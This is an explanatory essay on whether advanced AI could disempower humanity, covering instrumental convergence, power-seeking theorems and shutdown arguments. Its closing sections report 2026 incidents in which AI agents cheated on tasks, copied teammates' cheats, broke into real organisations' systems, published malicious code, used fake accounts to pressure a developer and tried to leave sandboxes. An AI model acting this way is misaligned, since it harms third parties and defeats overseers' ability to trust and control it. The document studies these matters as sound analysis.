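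In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the technology itself improves rapidly. They contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within a few hours. Self-driving cars went through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took more than two decades. Mistakes on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of learning only a little beyond the last.

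Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to new scientific knowledge. Some of the most valuable knowledge will probably require experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policies, and they think societies should not allow developers to expand such experiments rapidly. Further delays follow a discovery, as companies build products and users change how they work. Electric power had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. A system can't remove those limits by improving its own design, so they don't expect the feedback loop of AI research to lead to superintelligence.

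Their historical comparison fits medicine less well than it fits factories. A hospital doesn't have to reorganise to use a new pill, and Amodei points out that doctors and patients generally do use new medicines once these exist. Testing on people is the greater obstacle. Amodei answers that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit, whereas a drug with a large effect can win approval much faster. That reply is weaker for ageing, which he says happens over decades.

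In November 2026 the same two researchers and a colleague updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They criticise many AI company leaders for predicting that a century of progress will fit into a few years, and link to Amodei's essay as their example. They say this outlook often ignores organisational, regulatory and social bottlenecks, but that describes the essay poorly, because several pages of it are about those bottlenecks.

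Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. They accept the argument that AI can't cure diseases quickly because clinical trials take years, but call it "only the *starting point* of analysis", since the next question is whether researchers and regulators can make trials faster. They mention testing by computer simulation and changes to regulatory institutions. Amodei had suggested much the same in 2024. Both sides therefore think at least some of the delay can be removed, but disagree about how much of it AI and institutions will remove, and how soon.

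### Can a better mind avoid the waiting?

A better researcher may be able to reduce the number of steps in a project, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose people would need five two-year experiments, one after another, to find out how a treatment works. If an AI chose its experiments so well that it needed only two, the work would take four years instead of ten, even though each experiment would still take two years. Amodei expects AI to design experiments better and to learn more from the first round, so that it can focus the second on the key questions.

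The latest evidence from computer science suggests that AI agents don't yet have the judgement needed for open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues gave leading agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did, but in their test the problem was already defined and a computer could score the result. Biology involves both kinds of work, so an AI might become excellent at finding a molecule that binds to a given protein long before it could judge which protein matters in ageing.

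An AI could also run many experiments at once. If ten treatments each need a three-year test, testing them one after another takes 30 years, but testing them together takes three. This tenfold gain does not appear when Amdahl's law is applied to a single test, because each test still takes three years. However, running the tests together requires ten times as many laboratories, animals or volunteers at once, and it works only if no test depends on the result of another. Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent in this way.

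This explains why he is open to a thousand years of progress in as little as five to ten years but very sceptical about a hundred years in one, even though a thousand years in ten is the same hundredfold rate. A three-year sequence of animal experiments fits easily into ten years, however many other projects run alongside it, but it can't fit into one.

Finally, an AI might find ways to avoid some delays. Amodei suggests that it could develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build better instruments, or help improve the clinical trial system. He expects physical bottlenecks to restrict AI heavily at first and less over time. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that AI's wider effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't mean AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. However, new methods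 need testing too. Before relying on cells in a dish to show how a drug affects human ageing, researchers would have to compare the results with what happens in people.

### Does believing in one scenario commit you to the other?

An AI that killed everyone would have overcome formidable physical obstacles while people tried to stop it. Some people conclude that such an AI could also cure ageing, since the body is a physical system and repairing it is another hard technical problem. On this view, it would be strange for superintelligence to exist and people to survive but still die of old age at about 90. Kelly also links the two scenarios but doubts both. He regards a superhuman AI that brings either "super-abundance" or "super-slavery" as a myth, and his argument that thinking is no substitute for experiments applies to weapons as well as medicines.

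An AI's ability to heal people and its ability to harm them are less closely linked than they seem, because the two face different obstacles. A treatment for ageing has to help people without injuring them. To find out whether it does, researchers need trials with consenting volunteers and years of follow-up to detect slow side effects. Someone who wants to kill people doesn't need their consent or care about side effects. In his list of limiting factors, Amodei says that human constraints would slow down an aligned AI because it would not want to break laws or harm people. A misaligned AI might respect those constraints only when breaking them would get it caught.

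As a hypothetical example, suppose people would need ten years to develop a treatment: four of thinking, two of laboratory work, and four of trials and approval. If an AI made the thinking 100 times faster and changed nothing else, the treatment would take about six years. A harmful technology that needed the same thinking and laboratory work but no trials would take about two.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this difference, although they expect AI's economic effects to be slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say their argument about slow adoption does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Their original essay also leaves out military AI. Their case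 that medicine will change slowly is therefore not enough to dismiss the danger of an attack.

But attackers face physical obstacles too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that people don't learn from instructions. Governments can add to these obstacles, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, with little delay to most medical research. They can also speed up drug trials without giving attackers much help. Such policies affect how likely it is that an AGI able to greatly extend human life could also cause extinction.

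Extinction is also much harder to achieve than lesser harm. An attack that killed half of humanity would fall short of extinction and alert the survivors to the danger, whereas a medicine that works for half of patients is a success, and researchers can learn from the patients it fails. An AI could hardly rehearse killing everyone on Earth, so it would have to get an untested plan right while hiding its preparations or defeating all resistance. Developers of medicines can work openly, with help from hospitals, governments and paying customers.

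A person can therefore consistently expect one outcome and doubt the other. Someone might expect AI to extend life greatly, because it will have many willing helpers and decades to work, but doubt that it could ever kill everyone. Someone else might think that an AI could destroy humanity but that ageing would take far longer to understand. The two scenarios are closely linked only for someone who believes AI's abilities will be nearly unlimited, making both tasks easy. Even then, which task the AI took up would depend on its goals.

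If harming people takes fewer slow steps than healing them, AI could become capable of causing a catastrophe years before anyone could confirm that a treatment for ageing worked.

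## Why would a very capable AI act against people?

An AI able to kill people would still need a reason to do it. As Carlsmith noted, the reason need not be hatred. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow cites Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but could use their atoms for something else.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If programmers reversed the sign of a chess computer's scoring rule, the same calculating ability would make it very good at losing. Gallow's examples are superintelligences that want only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

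If the orthogonality thesis is true, and intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, we can't assume that an AI able to outwit everyone would also be kind. People who believe that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them reject the thesis. But the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that an AI with monstrous goals is likely. Yudkowsky describes humanity as a tiny circle on a map of all possible minds, but companies developing AI don't choose points on that map at random.

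Gallow mentions two related doubts. Much existing technology performs tasks without wanting anything, and smarter technology might do the same. Also, if developers train an AI for some task, it seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. He sets these doubts aside to test the rest of the argument, but a defender of the argument has to answer them by explaining how training could go wrong.

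### How training could go wrong

Developers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers inside a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals into code. Thorstad describes two kinds of error that can result from this process.

Reward mis-specification happens when developers reward an AI for something other than what they care about. In one simple simulation, an agent earned its reward by reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined the same error on a larger scale. In his example, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of drugs.

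In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be correct, but the AI learns a goal that matches it only in the training environment. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to seek the keys as well. It collected keys and ignored the chests where keys were plentiful. Another agent learned to harvest trees in a place with many of them. When researchers tested it in new places, it chopped so fast that it deforested them.

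Developers might not notice either error. The inner workings of even today's systems are hard to interpret, and an AI with the wrong goals would have a motive to hide them. Thorstad, who criticizes the wider argument, accepts that some errors of both kinds may occur and go unnoticed.

In the December 2025 version of its statement, MIRI says that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. It also expects AI to pass quickly through the human range of ability. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from never beating a professional to never losing to one. If general AI improved that fast, developers would have little time to study the mistakes of a system roughly as capable as themselves.

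Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made the case at greater length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow an AI more than they design it, and so can't choose what it ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced a species that likes sweetness so much that it invented sweeteners with no energy in them. The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a desire for another. It is weaker evidence that this will happen with AI, because engineers can notice an unwanted desire and retrain the system, while evolution had no foresight.

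### Why different goals would call for the same means

If instrumental convergence holds, AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, so a defender of the argument doesn't have to predict which wrong goal an AI would have. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for this idea in 2008, as did Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources as convergent goals.

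Keeping one's goals is the least obvious item on such lists. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney explains it with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed its goal to having as few as possible, the world would probably end up with fewer paperclips. The AI can foresee this outcome, which would be a disaster by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney adds that most of the other items are forms of power. An agent that survives keeps at least some ability to affect the world, and resources, information and intelligence increase that ability.

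Bostrom applied this to an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, an example much like his earlier giant calculator. He argued that in many situations such an AI would have reason to gather unlimited resources and, if it could, to eliminate potential threats. People might be among those threats, and the AI could also use their bodies as resources.

Tarsney lays out the argument that if most possible goals make power worth seeking, developers would need to be very confident that training had removed this tendency before they released a highly capable AI. Intelligence alone would not remove it if the orthogonality thesis is true, and nobody can easily check a system's goals before it has a real opportunity to act on them. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, mainly because he thinks alignment may not be very hard.

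### From useful power to seized power

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad divides it into separate claims and adds a stronger one that a prediction of catastrophe requires:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
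- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad doesn't dispute the first claim but argues that it doesn't establish the others. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow makes the same point without appealing to moral values. Being a billionaire would help him too, but he doesn't try to become one, since he would rather have the time. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own mind or gather resources, you would wait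 longer for the milk.

Defenders have told Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire power with few drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the AI's desires without saying so. His answer is only partly right, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail at a given plan whatever it wants, and a lower risk of failure makes ambitious plans more attractive to many kinds of agents.

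The step to the third claim is larger. Nearly everyone seeks some money, but very few people seek to rule the world. Thorstad doubts that this is only because they expect to fail, since most people find the prospect unappealing. A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), applies the same reasoning to survival. Staying switched on could help an agent with one of its goals while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. An existential catastrophe would also greatly hinder many of the goals an AI might have.

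That paper also discusses a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its off button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the counterexample of his dog, which would rather eat something revolting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request can change what an animal prefers to do, and perhaps developers could build an AI whose preferences can also be changed this way.

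Another gap concerns the word "goal". Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes between an agent that tends to bring something about and one that takes every opportunity to get more of it (a maximiser). A thermostat tends to keep a room at 68 degrees, whereas a maximiser with the same goal might rebuild the house, fund research and found a mining empire to keep the temperature steady. An AI that managed a supermarket chain could plan and forecast like a good executive without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains, because its training didn't produce that kind of behaviour. Grace also thinks buyers would avoid maximisers if these often caused damage, but she concedes that companies would still build systems more single-minded than is good for society, since some of the damage would fall on other people.

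These objections are strong against the claim that almost any capable AI would try to take over. But Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. If companies release many different systems over many years, a rare failure could be enough, provided the power-seeking system could overcome people and all the better-behaved AIs.

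### The power-seeking theorem

Informal arguments had not persuaded many critics, so some researchers tried to prove mathematically that AI agents would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021.

Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one permanent end state, or stay on and then choose between two permanent end states, A and B. Someone assigns the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. There are six ways to do this:

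| Reward for being off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |

Suppose an agent can either be switched off, which leads to one end state, or stay on, which lets it reach either of two others. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these end states. Staying on is best in four of them, because the highest reward is more likely to be in one of the two states the agent can reach by staying on. This is true even if the agent has no fear of being switched off. If staying on led to nine end states instead of two, it would be best in nine-tenths of all possible assignments.

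Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version. Their theorem covers any agent that moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, whatever the rewards are. It compares two acts that lead into separate regions, where the possible futures after the first include a relabelled copy of all the possible futures after the second. In the example, staying on meets this condition because A alone can stand in for the off state, and B is an additional option. Then, if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the first act will be optimal in at least as many shuffles as the second.

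They also defined power as, roughly, the reward an agent could get from a given position if it always chose well, averaged over the goals it might have. In the example, being off has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. Staying on has a power of about 2.67 because the agent can take the better of A and B. Positions with more options have at least as much power in most shuffles.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions look nothing like the game's real scoring, but under most of them the best policies still avoid dying straight away. The tendency has exceptions, and the dissertation describes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

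Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, for several reasons. The theorem concerns an agent that keeps its options open, for instance by not switching itself off, which is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that the best policies would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Power in their sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever these are, so even an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

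Thorstad next replaces the example's single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave and can only do something like count sheep. If Dreamland had eight end states and staying in the world had two, Dreamland would contain the highest reward in 80% of all reward assignments. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would go there, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender may reply that any intelligent agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value all those states about equally. Thorstad finds that reply reasonable, but it undermines the original argument, because we could no longer use the number of states on each side to predict what the agent is likely to choose.

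Thorstad's last and most fundamental objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so how it would act if someone shuffled them is irrelevant to what it does. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help across the street, rob, blackmail or murder. If someone shuffled how much he valued each of these four outcomes, helping her would rank first only a quarter of the time. That doesn't mean he had a three-quarters chance of harming her, or that he was harmless only by luck, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others. Training might do the same for an AI.

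Turner and Tadepalli had already addressed one limitation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They acknowledged that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and extended the work to a range of other decision-makers, including some that learn from experience. The result therefore depends less on perfect rationality, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's last objection, because it still concerns what happens across most settings of a decision-maker, and training doesn't choose settings at random.

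Turner later turned against arguments of this type in his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He compares them to an argument that neural networks can never learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. Almost every mathematical function that fits those 992 answers gives wrong answers to the other sums, so someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail. But such networks do learn to add, because training strongly favours some functions over others. One commenter replied that the researchers best known for counting arguments had never endorsed the version Turner attacks. A better version would need an estimate of how likely training is to produce each kind of goal, and nobody yet knows how to make that estimate for future systems.

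### What random goals would predict

Gallow approaches the question from the other direction. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what an ideally rational agent would then do. If it faces a single choice between two acts, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, or with a series of choices, he finds three biases:

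- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many situations it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
- It is more likely to choose acts that allow it more choices later.

The last bias resembles the theorem. Suppose the agent can take one prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose among nine others. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it will wait nine times out of ten. But Gallow shows that this bias differs from a desire to survive. Suppose the agent can instead take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so an agent with random desires is biased towards pulling the trigger.

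Gallow confirms only one of Bostrom's convergent goals, the preservation of one's present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that one, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. On a view like theirs, an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue something it wants, because it no longer wants it.

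Gallow also notes that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He therefore concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Tarsney's figures still give some cause for concern. He proves that when an agent with random desires chooses among *n* acts, the probability of its choosing any given act is at least 1/2^(*n*−1). That minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. If one of the four were an attempt to seize power, few people would accept that risk. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. But the minimum falls quickly, to about 0.2% with ten acts, and all of these numbers depend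 on random desires, which no company is trying to create.

Tarsney defines power differently and finds more support for instrumental convergence. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, as a large supply of money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as an increase in power, because an AI that stays on can either do nothing, with roughly the same outcome as being off, or do something else.

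Gallow would not accept that last step. He allows that an agent might care about its own acts and history as well as their results, in which case staying on and doing nothing is a different outcome from being off. An AI that wants to calculate pi might prefer not to take time from its calculations to fight humanity. Much of the disagreement between the two philosophers depends on whether an AI would care only about how the world turns out. Tarsney acknowledges that an aversion to seeking power could stop an agent from seeking it, but adds that an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the agent's preferences.

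He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position X lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Position Y lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should choose X, because Y leaves a one-in-twelve chance of the hated outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose Y, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome, compared with 11% under X. So we can't rank X and Y by power in a way that predicts the choice without knowing the agent's goals.

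Tarsney's result matters most for agents that could control almost everything. Near-absolute power would let an AI bring about nearly any outcome, so it would tempt most agents unless they already expected excellent results without it or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. In a world of many rivals, where grabbing power is dangerous and closes off other options, the theory predicts much less. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far one AI could get ahead of everyone else. It also depends on whether agents' goals conflict, because they compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. One agent's power is not always another's loss. If a group of friends will go along with any pizza topping that one of them suggests, each of them has absolute power over the order.

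### Understanding values and caring about them

Critics of the argument now cite language models as evidence against it. Russell's cancer story depends on an AI that takes its instructions literally. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older model, the same goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that language models' grasp of morality makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad also expects errors of generalisation to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, as happens with people.

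Grace gives a reason to think that an AI could learn human values accurately. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, because without one component, such as our dislike of boredom, the ideal future might be a single pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI that learns from many photographs produces convincing faces and almost never leaves it out. Someone writing down human values by hand might likewise forget boredom. She also notes that people's values differ, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from any particular person's without causing a disaster.

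Defenders answer that the hard part is making a superintelligence care about human values, and that they never expected understanding them to be hard. A superintelligence would understand human values very well, just as a good swindler understands what his victims want. Grace recognises a version of this problem, in which training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's goals could be almost anything.

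Some critics reply that models generally do what their users mean as well as understanding it. They add that models generally let people stop them and don't pursue long-term aims of their own unless someone trains them to. On this view, people who once thought it would be hard to build a general AI that behaved this way should now be more optimistic, even if much stronger systems might still go wrong.

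Bostrom had anticipated that weak systems would behave well. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by pleasing the sponsor in ordinary ways. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The AI need not have deceived anyone in the early years. Its goal was slightly wrong from the start, but this made no difference until the AI had better means of achieving it.

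If a weak AI would behave well whether its goals were good or bad, as this reply holds, then its good behaviour doesn't refute the argument, but it isn't a sign that something is wrong either. Defenders who expected machines to be unable to grasp what people meant were mistaken about language models and should lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The models are so far weaker evidence against the views of those who expected trouble only from far more capable systems.

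The critics' examples also answer a narrower worry than they seem to. GPT-4o interpreted Thorstad's typed instruction with common sense, but reward mis-specification is about what developers reward during training, which the AI may never see described in words. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, it may learn to pass the tests by any available means, even if it can explain that its users want a program that works. A model's answer to a moral question shows that it knows what people would approve of. It is easier to judge whether that knowledge guides its actions when the model has a long task, a forbidden shortcut would help, and it has no reason to think anyone is watching.

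## Do today's AI models show the kind of misalignment the argument needs?

Cheating on a task is different from pursuing a lasting goal of one's own, and both are different from being willing to disempower humanity for such a goal. The extinction argument depends on systems that would disempower humanity for their goals, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most of the misbehaviour that researchers documented in 2026 was cheating or something close to it.

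Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The model gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. A model with a lasting goal might instead pursue the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks, even when that lowers its score, or act during training to keep its goals from changing. Nobody can safely test whether a model would disempower humanity, so researchers have to judge from smaller-scale behavior, such as how much a model will harm other people to finish a job.

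METR (2026) sorts incidents by deceptiveness and by overreach, meaning how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. An incident that ranks high on both is more worrying than ordinary cheating. But neither scale measures how long a goal lasts, and an agent could lie and break rules for hours just to complete its assigned task.

### How often models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes a measure of how often 20 AI models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, told to free up space in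 shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. But a model's rate depends on the tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most would not admit it when the testers asked.

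Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code just to pass the test.

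Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted". An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20% when the earlier cheat had no label, but only to 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

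The cheating looks more like imitation than pursuit of a goal. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

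Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently in other experiments. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Contagion matters to the extinction argument because a rare power-seeking system would otherwise have to overcome all the better-behaved ones. Vaid's results suggest that some of those might copy it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements, and false proofs spread through their shared library. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking the fakes, warning others and filing complaints, but they had no way to enforce the rules and could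 not stop the cheating.

### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. It found these cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth among runs that this search had missed, and a much wider search then found no others as serious. Each model's task was to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

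Anthropic analysed the cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The worst involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a real company's database. Along the way, it looked for money and a phone number because its plan required them, a very small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

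Mythos 5's written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, mostly described the internet as a simulation. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

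The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that it might be, but had no clear effect on the model's actions. Telling the model outright that the target was live stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. Reminding the model which systems were within the task stopped it in 90% of replays if the reminder came just before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier.

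The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, although in most replays it carried on. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit the exercise, and attacked outside systems after a fault in the test prevented it from quitting.

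Anthropic attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", which favours whatever lets the model continue, and to "recklessness", a willingness to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, cooperation between models or attempts to hide evidence. The incidents are therefore closer to Russell's story about a cure for cancer, in which a system does terrible harm while carrying out its instructions, than to an AI with plans of its own, though they did far less harm than the system in the story. Mythos 5 also mostly stopped when the evidence was conclusive.

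A separate test by AISI involved more deception. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

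### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

None of these findings shows a model pursuing a lasting goal of its own, but a habit of cheating might develop into broader misbehavior. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also misbehaved in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, reports some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

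In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For its September assessment, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack and ran eight of its released models in it. None of them attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. Flawed rewards can therefore teach a model more than the particular trick they reward, as one would expect from the theory of misgeneralised goals.

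The real attack also raised the question of whether agents would conspire. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated beforehand. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, is more cautious. It thinks agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the messages may have encouraged misbehaviour already under way, but there is less reason to think they corrupted well-behaved agents.

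### Can training reduce these failures?

Anthropic compared its models in two kinds of simulated situation. In one, the model could not solve a hacking exercise within the permitted systems. In the other, it could not finish a programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it works. The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved, with newer models generally listed lower down.

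| Claude model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have become much rarer, but severely harmful acts have not declined steadily. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. An automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

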